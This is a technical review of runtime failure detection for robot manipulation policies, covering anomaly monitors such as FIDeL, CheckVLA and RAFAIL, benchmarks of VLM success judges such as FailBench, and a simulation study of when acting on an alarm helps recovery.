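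New kinds of object are the easiest case for an OOD detector, since a network that knows only cats and dogs must be wrong about a frog. All the missed errors were therefore on familiar images, and their share of the total depends on how often new objects appear. Suppose a network gets 600 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of new objects. The perfect detector catches the 10,000 errors on new objects and misses the other 600, so it catches 94% of all errors. If the test adds only 100 new images, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A robot that works in the same kitchen every day is probably closer to the second case.

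Good OOD scores can also mislead people who are choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that the rankings changed depending on whether the target was OOD detection or catching the network's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal features for known images and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD results did not show this. When they left out the training images that the network got wrong, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections. Agia and colleagues had a similar reason for excluding rollouts with damaged box lids from Sentinel's calibration.

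Novelty detection is still useful. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin (2026), treats it as one of three complementary kinds of monitoring. In their example, a vision system looks for the runway as an aircraft lands. One monitor checks that the aircraft is in the position the system was designed for, another compares the image with the training data, and a third looks for signs of error in the vision model's internal features. The first two checks can disagree. Only 64% of the 12,212 images supplied for training met the operating conditions Dario and colleagues had defined, and they removed the rest before training.

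### The BotFails dataset

A frame from a robot's camera has no single right answer, so to apply this argument to robots, someone must decide which oddities endanger the task. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) did this for their dataset, BotFails, in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*.

BotFails covers ten tasks that people performed by remotely controlling a real robot arm. Six are domestic: clearing away dishes, setting the table, making coffee, pouring coffee, sorting groceries, and sorting fruit and vegetables. The four industrial tasks are sorting screws, measuring a voltage, pressing buttons and soldering. The recordings include camera images, proprioception and written instructions.

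Every BotFails task has several kinds of anomaly. Some are harmless, such as an unknown object in the scene or a person walking past in the background. Others are failures, including clumsy handling and what Rolland and colleagues call semantic mistakes, which presumably include putting a vegetable with the fruit. BotFails therefore seems to contain some wrong objectives as well as execution failures. One set of labels marks frames with any anomaly, and another marks only those with a failure. A frame with a passer-by is positive only in the first set. Researchers can score the same detector against either set.

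Remote control allowed many kinds of mistake to be included, but a person's mistakes may not look like a learned policy's. Rolland and colleagues therefore also used Real-π, a set of recordings of a policy named ACT doing a soldering task. These recordings are more realistic but contain fewer kinds of anomaly, because nobody could control what the policy did wrong.

### A spilled cup and a passer-by

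Rolland and colleagues also built FIDeL, a monitor that uses camera images and needs no access to the policy. Two of their BotFails examples, a spilled cup and a person walking past in the top left corner of the image, show how its three stages work.

The first stage measures how far the current image is from the demonstrations. FIDeL learns from at most a few dozen demonstrations and builds its memory from half of them. A pretrained image network divides each frame into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. For every moment of the task and every patch, the memory holds the average and standard deviation of these numbers across the demonstrations. When the robot runs, FIDeL computes a distance *c*(*p*, *q*) between each patch *p* of the new frame and each stored patch *q*. It measures this distance in standard deviations, so numbers that vary a lot between demonstrations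 count for less.

It then uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection to another. For each stored moment *t*, the cost is

W(*t*) = min Σ γ(*p*, *q*) × *c*(*p*, *q*),

where γ(*p*, *q*) is the amount of weight moved from patch *p* to patch *q*, and the minimum is over all ways of moving it. All patches have equal weight and both frames have the same number of them, so the cheapest plan can pair them one to one, and W(*t*) is then the average distance between partners. (FIDeL uses a faster approximation.) The anomaly score is the lowest W(*t*) over all stored moments. The moment with the lowest cost also indicates how far the task has progressed, even if the robot is slower than the demonstrators.

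Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frame has 100 patches, each normally at a distance of 1 from its partner. The spill changes eight patches on the table, which are now at a distance of 6. The score rises from 1 to (92 × 1 + 8 × 6)/100 = 1.4. If the passer-by changes eight patches by the same amount, the score is also 1.4. This stage can't tell the two events apart because it measures how much of the image has changed and by how much, whatever the cause.

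Matching patches in this way allows for a cup that stands slightly to one side, because its patches can pair with stored patches from a neighbouring position. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance of small changes can also hide misplaced objects.

The second stage compares each patch's score with a limit that varies with the time and the region of the image. The limit is the patch's average score at that moment in the demonstrations left out of the memory, plus a margin set by conformal calibration. The margin is wider where scores normally vary more. FIDeL flags the frame if more than a user-chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits. In the example, if every limit is 2 and the user chooses 5%, both events trigger an alarm, because each puts 8% of the patches over the limit. The passer-by would not trigger an alarm if people had often walked through that corner during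 the demonstrations, because the limits there would be higher. The user can also mask the corner, but then FIDeL would miss anything that went wrong there.

The guarantee behind these limits is fairly weak. With 40 demonstrations, FIDeL puts 20 into its memory and divides the other 20 between estimating the averages and setting the margin. If the split is even, ten are left for the margin, which is too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. FIDeL also sets the limits from human demonstrations, an approach that did not work for Sentinel's thresholds. BotFails cannot show whether FIDeL has the same problem, because people also controlled the robot in the test recordings.

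In the third stage, FIDeL sends each flagged frame to Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small VLM, along with the user's description of the task, the demonstration frame from the matching moment, and a heatmap of the patches that differ most. It prompts the VLM to identify what has changed and classify the change as harmless or as a failure. For the spill, the heatmap highlights the table, where the cup is upright in the demonstration and spilled in the new frame. For the passer-by, it highlights a person in the background, away from the work. The VLM should keep the first alarm and cancel the second. Rolland and colleagues do not report its answers for these two frames, so the evidence for this stage comes from their overall results.

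### What the filter gains and loses

The first results are for the anomaly score alone, before any threshold or VLM. The table gives the AUROC in percent, computed over single frames, counting every anomaly, harmless or not, as a positive. The autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, gives a high score to anything it reconstructs badly.

| Anomaly score | BotFails | Soldering (Real-π) |
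|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 70.5 | 86.7 |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 65.2 | 82.6 |
| Autoencoder | 49.9 | 81.1 |
| STAC, from Sentinel | Needs a policy | 53.6 |

FIDeL scored highest on both datasets, but every method did worse on the more varied BotFails recordings, and the autoencoder did no better than guessing. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, this is also the wrong test, because it rewards methods for flagging the harmless passer-by. The test probably penalises STAC most, because STAC's score should stay low when a stray screw on the bench doesn't change the policy's plans, and the test counts that as a miss.

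Rolland and colleagues then switched to the failure labels, so that harmless anomalies counted as normal. On the soldering data, the true negative rate of FIDeL's first two stages fell by 23 percentage points. Such a fall can happen without any change in the detector. Suppose a detector raises alarms on 10 of 100 ordinary frames and on 36 of 40 frames with a harmless anomaly. Its true negative rate is 90% if only the ordinary frames count as normal, but 67% (94 of 140) if the harmless anomalies do too. The size of the fall therefore depends partly on how many harmless anomalies the recordings contain, and more of them would make it larger.

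Adding the VLM recovered much of the loss. The full system detected 85.8% of failure frames, but its true negative rate was 74.8%, so about a quarter of the frames without a failure still caused an alarm. Rolland and colleagues do not name the dataset for these two figures, though the figures directly follow the soldering result. They report that FIDeL's failure-detection accuracy on BotFails was about 17 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

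The VLM receives only frames that the earlier stages have flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not raise them. Each alarm it wrongly cancels adds a false negative to those from the first two stages. In one soldering rollout that Rolland and colleagues plot, it removed several false alarms but introduced what they call a small number of false negatives. They do not give a total for the whole test. The VLM is also slow, so a detector that raises many false alarms would slow the monitor down.

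### Training on harmless variations

FIDeL relies on a general-purpose model to recognise what is harmless, whereas *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor on examples of harmless variation. The VLA being monitored commits to 50 actions at a time and receives no new camera images until it has finished them. If an object slips from the gripper early on, the arm can continue for several seconds as if it still held the object.

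To detect this, CheckVLA uses a world model, a network that predicts the next camera observations if the planned actions have their normal effect. A second network computes a risk score from the differences between the predicted and actual observations. When the score crosses a conformal threshold, the VLA replans the remaining actions.

Liu and colleagues tested how much a robot's planned actions help a monitor detect deviations. They disturbed simulated kitchen tasks by pushing objects or the robot, shifting its joints or moving things it needed. The full monitor, which used the planned actions, caught 77.9% of these deviations early enough to allow a repair and intervened needlessly in about 5% of ordinary successful runs. A version that predicted the next view without the planned actions caught 48.6%, at a similar rate of needless interventions. The robot's own actions cause some of what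 looks novel to a camera, and the planned actions help the monitor predict those changes.

However, they cannot explain a passer-by or a knock to the camera. Liu and colleagues therefore added harmless deviations, after which the task still succeeded, to the risk score's training data and labelled them as normal. The table compares this version of the score with one trained without those deviations.

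| Measure | Without harmless examples | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Needless first interventions, harmless variations | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| Runs spoiled by intervening, harmless variations | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Needless first interventions, ordinary runs | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Deviations caught in time | 79.0% | 77.9% |

Training on harmless variations more than halved the needless interventions and reduced the share of deviations caught in time by only 1.1 percentage points. The true reduction may be even smaller, because the version trained without harmless variations also intervened more often in ordinary runs, exceeding the 5% target, and a monitor that raises more alarms will tend to catch more deviations.

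All of these results come from simulation, and the 6.5% is a measurement on particular variations, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

### Can a list of harmless cases ever be complete?

Nobody can list everything harmless that might happen in a kitchen. CheckVLA's test used four harmless variations: slight camera jitter, brief partial occlusion, an irrelevant change in the background, and a small displacement that corrected itself. It did not include, for example, a child's balloon drifting past the table.

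Liu and colleagues' results count against part of this objection. Their harmless training examples omitted at least two of the four types of variation used in the test. The rate of needless interventions ranged from 5.6% of runs for background changes to 7.4% for occlusion, so it was at most 7.4% even for the types missing from training. The monitor seems to have learned something more general than a list of the variations in its training examples. But all four variations were mild, and the results give little evidence about stronger or stranger ones.

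Another approach is to specify what matters and ignore everything else. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) does this with pairs of objects, such as the gripper and a cup, or a cup and the bowl it should be emptied into. Before deployment, a VLM identifies the relevant objects in successful demonstrations and ranks the pairs by importance at different stages of the task. Smaller networks learn these rankings, so the robot doesn't need to run a VLM during the task. A separate novelty detector monitors each pair, and its alarm counts only while that pair is important.

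Schneider and colleagues tested this on 178 real rollouts of three tasks, in which they moved objects to new positions and put unrelated ones in the background. RAFAIL detected 58.5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11.6% of successes, a balanced accuracy of 73.4%. The best alternative, the entropy score from FIPER, reached 65.2%. When they removed RAFAIL's check on importance, detection rose to 85.9%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 69.8% and balanced accuracy fell. Across the 43 successes and 135 failures, the check had cancelled false alarms on 25 successful rollouts and correct alarms on 37 failed ones.

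A list of what matters can also be incomplete, which leads to missed failures rather than the false alarms caused by gaps in a list of harmless cases. Schneider and colleagues warn that RAFAIL may miss failures involving objects it does not track, or contact forces that do not show in the objects' shapes or positions. For example, it could miss the robot knocking over a vase that appeared in none of the demonstrations, because no pair includes the vase.

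FIDeL's VLM has no fixed list, so it could in principle recognise the balloon as harmless. But it still needs a definition of harm, and Rolland and colleagues define failures as anomalies that compromise the completion of the task. That definition works for a person walking past in the background. But if the same person leans towards a hot soldering iron, the robot may still finish the joint, and a VLM that checks only for task failure could cancel the alarm. A prompt that also mentioned people's safety might prevent this, but BotFails' failure labels follow the same task-based definition, so they would not show whether the prompt worked.

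### Right actions in the wrong order

Some failures contain nothing unusual in any single image. Suppose a robot has to press a red, a green and a blue button in that order, and it presses the green one first. FIDeL compares the frame with every stored moment, and the closest match is the moment when the demonstrators pressed green. The distance is small, so FIDeL raises no alarm and doesn't send the frame to the VLM. The same happens when the robot goes back to press red.

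FIDeL misses the error because it searches the whole task for the best match and does not require the matches to move forward in time. This lets it follow robots that work faster or slower than the demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues list errors of order among its limitations and give a sequence of button presses as an example. Even if something else triggered an alarm, the VLM could not catch the error, because it receives one frame from the demonstration and one current frame, and neither shows which button was pressed first.

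The scene sometimes shows which steps the robot has already done. If each button stays lit after the robot presses it, a frame with only the green light on matches nothing in the demonstrations, and FIDeL may detect it. If the lights go out, the monitor needs a memory of earlier steps. CheckVLA stores up to eight earlier frames during a task, mainly to give the VLA a record of what it has already done when it replans. With this memory, the robot undid 0.18 finished steps per run, down from 1.34. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the memory helps detect steps done in the wrong order.

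FIDeL could record the sequence of matching moments, which it already computes, and raise an alarm when they come out of order. This might work for the buttons, but it could cause false alarms when a robot sets a table. Putting down the knife before the fork would be harmless, even if every demonstrator started with the fork. The demonstrations alone do not show which sequences matter.

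## FailBench: judging from video whether the robot succeeded

A VLM can also judge the whole recording after the robot has finished, whereas FIDeL's VLM receives only one current frame. Its task is then simpler, because it only has to decide whether the robot carried out the instruction. It needs no access to the policy, so engineers can use the same VLM to judge many different robots.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes four uses for a VLM's verdict on whether a robot succeeded. The verdict can reward a policy that is learning by trial and error, filter recordings for training data, label results in evaluations that rank policies, or trigger a retry. Engineers usually treat the verdict as true and rarely test the VLM thoroughly first.

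The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. When it is used as a reward, a false "success" teaches the policy to repeat a failure. When it is used to filter training data, a false "success" keeps a failed attempt as an example to copy. If a robot uses the verdict to decide whether to retry, a false "success" leaves the failure uncorrected, while a false "failure" can make the robot repeat a finished task and perhaps undo it.

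For evaluations, the damage can be calculated. Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a share *p* of rollouts, and the VLM has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*. The evaluation then reports a success rate of

*p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*),

which adds the successes that the VLM accepts to the failures that it misses. If two policies differ by 20 percentage points in their true success rates, the reported difference is 20 × (*d* − *f*) points. Since *d* − *f* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, a VLM with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 reports a difference of about 11 points, and one with 0.60 reports only 4. This assumes that the VLM makes errors at the same rates for both policies. If one policy's failures are harder to spot on camera, the worse policy could even come out ahead.

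### Fourteen sources and thirteen detectors

Earlier tests of failure detectors mostly used recordings from a single project, with one robot, one camera arrangement and one way of producing failures. Navasardyan and colleagues combined 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures, from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. They kept each source's own labels, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

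Three quarters of the failures happened unstaged while a policy or a human operator controlled the robot. Most of the others were deliberate mistakes or were created afterwards by altering a successful example. A detector can do well on artificial failures by recognising traces of how someone made them, which would not help with a real robot.

Because FailBench combines datasets, it also combines their definitions of failure. It counts a recording from BotFails, one of these datasets, as failed if any frame has an anomaly label. If Navasardyan and colleagues used the labels for all anomalies instead of those for failures only, a successful recording with a passer-by in it would count as a failure, and a VLM that rightly ignored the passer-by would be marked wrong.

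The FailBench evaluation covered six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work, and five detectors built specifically for robot failures. Each was given the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the attempt had succeeded. The table shows balanced accuracy for nine of these systems, both averaged over the 13 sources that contain successes and failures and separately for three of those sources.

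| Detector | All 13 sources | Staged errors (RoboFAC) | Assembly (REASSEMBLE) | Altered instructions (BridgeDataV2-Fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (smallest general model) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Guardian (specialist) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| RoboReward-8B (specialist) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
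| ViFailback-8B (specialist) | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B (specialist) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| FailSense (specialist) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about one attempt in four. On the assembly recordings, in which a person used a robot arm to attach parts to a standard task board and remove them, no detector scored above 0.60. With only 124 recordings, a score of 0.60 is consistent with a true score of about 0.51 to 0.69, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Gemma scored slightly higher, 0.61, when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again on the same recordings for a later experiment.

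FailBench argues that the visual evidence matters more than the robot or the task. It suggests that VLMs mostly notice when a robot moves the wrong object and mostly miss failures that depend on contact, such as a gripper closing on nothing. This is plausible, but it rests on an informal inspection of a small share of the errors, and the paper acknowledges that it has no statistical support. The RoboFAC results also count against a simple version of the claim, since Gemma scored 0.95 on that subset even though a third of its failures are grasping errors. Those failures were staged, which may make them easier to see.

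### Do newer models do better?

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several on recordings from ArmnetBench, a collection of attempts by low-cost robot arms. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93% using only four frames per attempt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on the part of FailBench drawn from ArmnetBench. However, that part contains only attempts by the collection's most successful policy, whose failures may be subtler, so progress in VLMs may explain only some of the difference.

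RoboJev, an open model that Chen trained to judge robot videos, did worse in unfamiliar settings. It scored 95% on the ArmnetBench recordings but 78% on 459 attempts from labs and robot set-ups that were not in its robot training data. The model Chen started from scored 79% on the same attempts, so the extra training did not improve performance in new settings. GPT-6 Astra ranked those attempts slightly less well than RoboJev, but it received fewer frames.

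Some recordings don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. One person watched 200 videos that robot owners had shared online and found 65 too ambiguous to label. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, so RoboJev's 93% on this collection applies only to the 135 clear cases. A VLM that must answer "success" or "failure" would have had to guess on many of the 65 ambiguous videos, and a camera angle can mislead people as well as models.

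### Why specialised training helped so little

Recorded failures are scarce, so developers of specialised detectors often make their own. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this by altering successful demonstrations. In simulation, they changed the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open when it should have closed. With real recordings, they usually kept the images and changed the written instruction, so a video of a robot moving a spoon might be paired with an instruction to move a fork. In other cases, they replaced the final image with the first, so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. They trained Guardian, which is based on the general VLM InternVL3-8B, on about 31,000 examples, including successes and faulty plans.

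Guardian does well on data similar to its training data. Navasardyan and colleagues measured 0.85 on BridgeDataV2-Fail, which Pacaud and colleagues made by this method, and 0.74 on UR5-Fail, which Pacaud's team recorded in its own lab. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.60, while InternVL3-8B, the general model it was built from, averaged 0.64. Overall, all five specialists averaged less than the general models they were built from. The difference was negligible for Guardian and FailSense, but ViFailback-8B scored nine percentage points lower.

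Some of the specialist models' published scores were also less impressive than they seemed. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the recordings were failures, so always outputting "failure" would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's RoboFAC recordings, the model flagged all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, giving a balanced accuracy of (30/30 + 2/30)/2 = 0.53.

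Detectors that score individual frames have similar trouble with new conditions. In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) trained several to find mistakes such as dropped objects and collisions. The best had an AUROC of 0.95 for the tasks and types of mistake in its training data. When both were new, no detector exceeded 0.70 with all frames pooled. Dura and colleagues also tested FIDeL, which scored 0.63 under those conditions but had no demonstrations of the new tasks for comparison.

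A specialist model can still be useful in conditions similar to those it was trained on. Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check each step on a real robot and allowed up to three retries. The robot performed three tasks, with 20 ordinary runs of each and 20 in which a person moved or swapped the objects. The table gives the combined results.

| Verifier | Successes, ordinary runs | Successes, disturbed runs |
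|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without extra training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained model helped when there was an error to correct. In ordinary runs the robot did slightly worse with it than with no verifier, probably because false alarms interrupted steps that had gone well, though a difference of six successes could also be chance. Guardian's advantage fits the FailBench results. The robot was the same type of arm as in UR5-Fail, where Guardian scored 0.74 and its base model 0.58.

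### A well-executed task that is not the one instructed

A robot told to lift the red block might smoothly lift the blue one instead. Its movements look normal, but it behaves as if it had the wrong objective. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such cases, which they call semantic misalignment.

FailBench uses demonstrations from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of 34 tasks, and pairs half of them with an instruction for a different task of the same type. For example, a video of the robot rotating a pink block to the right might come with an instruction to rotate it to the left. The robot moves something competently in every video, so a detector cannot identify the failures by checking for competent movement alone.

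I-FailSense uses a small VLM with three billion parameters. Grislain and colleagues first trained the VLM to answer "success" or "fail", then attached three small classifiers to different layers of its language model. The VLM's answer counts as two votes and each classifier's as one, so the VLM is overruled only if all three classifiers disagree with it. The full system reached 91% accuracy on held-out CALVIN examples with one camera, compared with 58% for GPT-4o.

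On FailBench, where the detector is called FailSense, the version trained on CALVIN scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The two tests differ in both the type of failure and the images, and the intermediate results help to separate these effects. Each test in the table below has roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are comparable.

| Test of I-FailSense | Main type of failure | Images | Score |
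|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, own test | Wrong instruction | Same simulator as in training | 0.91 |
| DROID, own test | Wrong instruction | Real robots | 0.56–0.62 |
| DROID, after training the classifiers on it | Wrong instruction | Real robots | 0.71–0.74 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail, in FailBench | Wrong instruction | Real robots | 0.64 |
| Average over 13 FailBench sources | Execution failure | Mostly real robots | 0.50 |

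BridgeDataV2-Fail is the part of FailBench closest to the question I-FailSense was built to answer. Navasardyan and colleagues describe its failures as altered trajectories, but Pacaud and colleagues say most came from altered instructions. I-FailSense scored 0.64 on it, slightly above its results on real video in its developers' own test. Most of the fall from 0.91 therefore seems to come from leaving the simulator in which it was trained. The change of question probably accounts for much of the remaining fall, from about 0.6 to 0.5. FailBench alone is not enough to conclude that I-FailSense cannot recognise a wrong instruction, but its results on real video in the developers' test are not much better.

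Grislain and colleagues also claim that their detector, I-FailSense, generalises to execution failures, because it caught 89% of them in a test based on another simulator. All 400 examples in that test were failures, so a detector that always answered "fail" would have scored 100%. When Pacaud and colleagues ran I-FailSense on execution failures from three real-world collections, its accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.53.

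Even a perfect detector of this kind could only compare the video with the written instruction. Swapped instructions also produce clear mismatches, whereas the instructions people give are often ambiguous. If an owner asks for "the mug" when there are two on the table, the video matches the instruction whichever mug the robot brings.

### A lean towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning to find out why it made mistakes. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful detail, but Gemma still answered "success". When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, yet Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it.

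Extra cameras did not always prevent this. In one recording, the gripper never closed on some grapes, but from one angle they appeared to be between its jaws. Two other views showed the grapes still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success".

Gemini 3 Flash made similar errors on REFLECT, the one source that contains only failures. It recognised 12 of the 30 failures in the main test and 17 in a later run. But not every model leans towards answering "success". RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" to almost everything, and in the CALVIN test by Grislain and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted only a quarter of the correctly executed tasks when given one camera view. Anyone planning to use a VLM's verdicts therefore needs to measure both error rates on recordings from their own robot.

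Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, and concluded that more reasoning does not remove the bias. Their comparison cannot establish this, because difficult recordings may cause both longer reasoning and more errors. Pacaud and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by training one version of Guardian to reason before answering and another to answer immediately. Reasoning raised accuracy on execution failures from 0.80 to 0.83, but each answer took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.7.

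Cropping the images gave a similarly modest improvement, raising average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the robot had succeeded. They then cropped the recordings from fixed cameras to that rectangle and asked Gemini for a verdict as before. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain was 11 percentage points, on simulated scenes with small objects in a wide view, while assembly improved by only two points.

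Cropping appears to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image made the results worse. Combining models helped little. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78 overall, two points above the best single detector, and only 0.55 on assembly.

### A peg that stops just short

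Suppose a robot has to push a peg 20 mm into a hole, and the peg jams at 17 mm. The table uses invented numbers to show what three kinds of sensor would register if the gripper held the peg firmly, and if the peg instead slipped upwards in the gripper as the hand kept descending.

| What happens | Outside camera | Joint readings | Force readings at the wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg reaches the bottom | Peg looks inserted | Hand stops at the expected height | Force rises when the hand reaches that height |
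| Peg jams, gripper holds it | Peg looks inserted | Hand stops 3 mm too high | Force rises 3 mm too early |
| Peg jams and slips in the gripper | Peg looks inserted | Hand stops at the expected height | Force rises 3 mm too early |

If a camera covers a workspace 1.3 m wide with 640 pixels, each pixel covers about 2 mm, so the visible difference is one or two pixels, and the gripper may hide it. A wrist camera would show more detail, but from above it might not show how deep the peg is. Cropping the outside view removes clutter but adds no detail.

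Joint readings can easily resolve 3 mm, but they give the position of the hand, and the robot has to infer the position of the peg. If the peg slips, the hand still ends up where it should, so the joint readings look normal. The force sensor registers contact in all three cases. To tell the bottom of the hole from a jam, the monitor must combine the force and joint readings to determine how far down the hand was when the force rose.

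Once the gripper lets go of the peg, the joint and force readings contain no information about it, so only a camera can show whether it then springs out of the hole. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images and text, so their results don't show how much the other signals would have helped.

### When the robot has already logged a success

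Many robots use their own joint readings to determine whether they have succeeded. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, used a simulation to study attempts that such a check had wrongly accepted. Two robot arms followed a fixed script to either pass a cube from one to the other or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction to make some attempts fail, then collected, for each task, 500 attempts that the robot had logged as successful. The simulator's exact object positions showed that 47.6% of these transfers and 31.8% of these insertions had failed. These rates depend on a deliberately simple check and the disturbances Bedi chose, so they don't show how often real robots make this error.

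Bedi then trained two small detectors for each task to find the false successes. One used statistics of the joint speeds, and the other used only the object's horizontal position, vertical position and apparent size in the final camera image. The table shows the results on 150 attempts at each task that were not in the training data.

| Task | Signal | False successes caught | True successes wrongly flagged |
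|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 3% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 1% |

Joint speeds revealed most failed transfers because an arm moves differently when it carries no cube. But the differences were tiny. In the first part of the movement, the average speed measure was 0.8608 for failed transfers and 0.8598 for successful ones. The simulated sensors had no noise, and Bedi expects real noise to hide differences this small. For insertion, the script also steered the arm towards the peg's true position, so its movement reflected how far the peg had shifted, which helped the detector predict the outcome. Bedi therefore treats the joint-speed figures as upper limits.

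The camera figures are probably optimistic too, since the detector could find the object by its colour in a clean simulated image. The failures were also easier to see than the peg that jams at 17 mm, because the failed pegs ended up away from the socket. This may explain why three numbers from one image worked so well when large VLMs did little better than guessing on real assembly. Adding force readings to the joint speeds made no measurable difference, possibly because the failed pegs never entered the socket and so could not jam in it.

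### Falsified sensor readings

All of these methods rely on the readings being genuine. If someone replaces a robot's camera feed with an old recording of a successful insertion, a monitor that uses the same camera as the policy receives the same false images, so its verdict adds no independent evidence. A defender therefore needs signals that the same tampering cannot reach. For example, the robot can check whether the arm in the video moves when the joint sensors register movement, and whether the force rises when the peg appears to touch the board. These checks work only if the sensors are independent, because an intruder who controls one computer can falsify every signal that passes through it. A mismatch doesn't show which reading is false, and it can have an innocent cause. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a passing car that splashes water over a laser scanner, which keeps working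 but returns useless data for a few seconds. They recommend filtering out such data without raising an alarm about the robot's behaviour. They also point out that monitors do not check the assumptions behind their definition of normal behaviour, one of which is that the camera feed is real. A reasonable compromise is to ignore brief mismatches when the robot can safely wait, and to stop it and call a person if they persist.

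## RESCUE: when an alarm is worth acting on

When someone stops a robot, the objects have to be put back, and if the alarm was false, the robot loses an attempt that would have succeeded. Detection rates and AUROC don't account for these drawbacks. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people are better off acting on a monitor's alarms than ignoring them.

In one simulated rollout, a robot with a loose grip drops a block where it can hardly reach it. Left alone, the robot keeps trying until time runs out. If someone resets the scene, the robot finishes the task sooner, even counting the time the reset takes. An alarm is useful here, but it would be harmful if the robot were about to pick the block up again.

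### Replaying the same moment

A real robot goes through each moment only once, so nobody can observe what happens both with and without an alarm. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same moment as often as they like.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks from LIBERO-Spatial and altered versions from LIBERO-Plus. Every 8 or 10 steps, when the policy was due to plan its next actions, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They later restored saved states many times, and from each they tried both letting the policy continue and running a scripted recovery first. In the recovery, the arm froze, put down and released whatever it was holding, and backed away before the policy resumed. This took 20 to 30 of the rollout's 220 steps, and the robot got no extra time. Small random changes to the arm's movements made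 the repeated runs differ.

The third response was to stop and reset the scene. They did not simulate it, because a reset begins a fresh attempt, and they could calculate the average cost of an attempt from the ordinary rollouts.

The study covered 1,562 ordinary rollouts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restored branches. The comparison depends on each restored state matching the original, so the study also replayed 3,000 saved states without changing anything. The robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time.

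### The last recoverable moment

A moment is recoverable if at least one available response gives the robot a good enough chance of finishing in the time left. The main analysis set "good enough" at 50%. The last recoverable moment is then

H = the latest *t* at which the best available response succeeds with probability ≥ 0.5.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimated each probability from four branches, or 16 if the result was close to the threshold. They used a cautious estimate, the lower quartile of the plausible values, so two successes out of four were not enough. In one failed rollout, step 48 was the last recoverable moment, and step 56 was too late.

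The table shows how many failed rollouts had any recoverable moment under each response. The last two rows are for versions of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by random errors in its movements.

| Policy and tasks | Failed rollouts | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate errors, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
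| OpenVLA-OFT with larger errors, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

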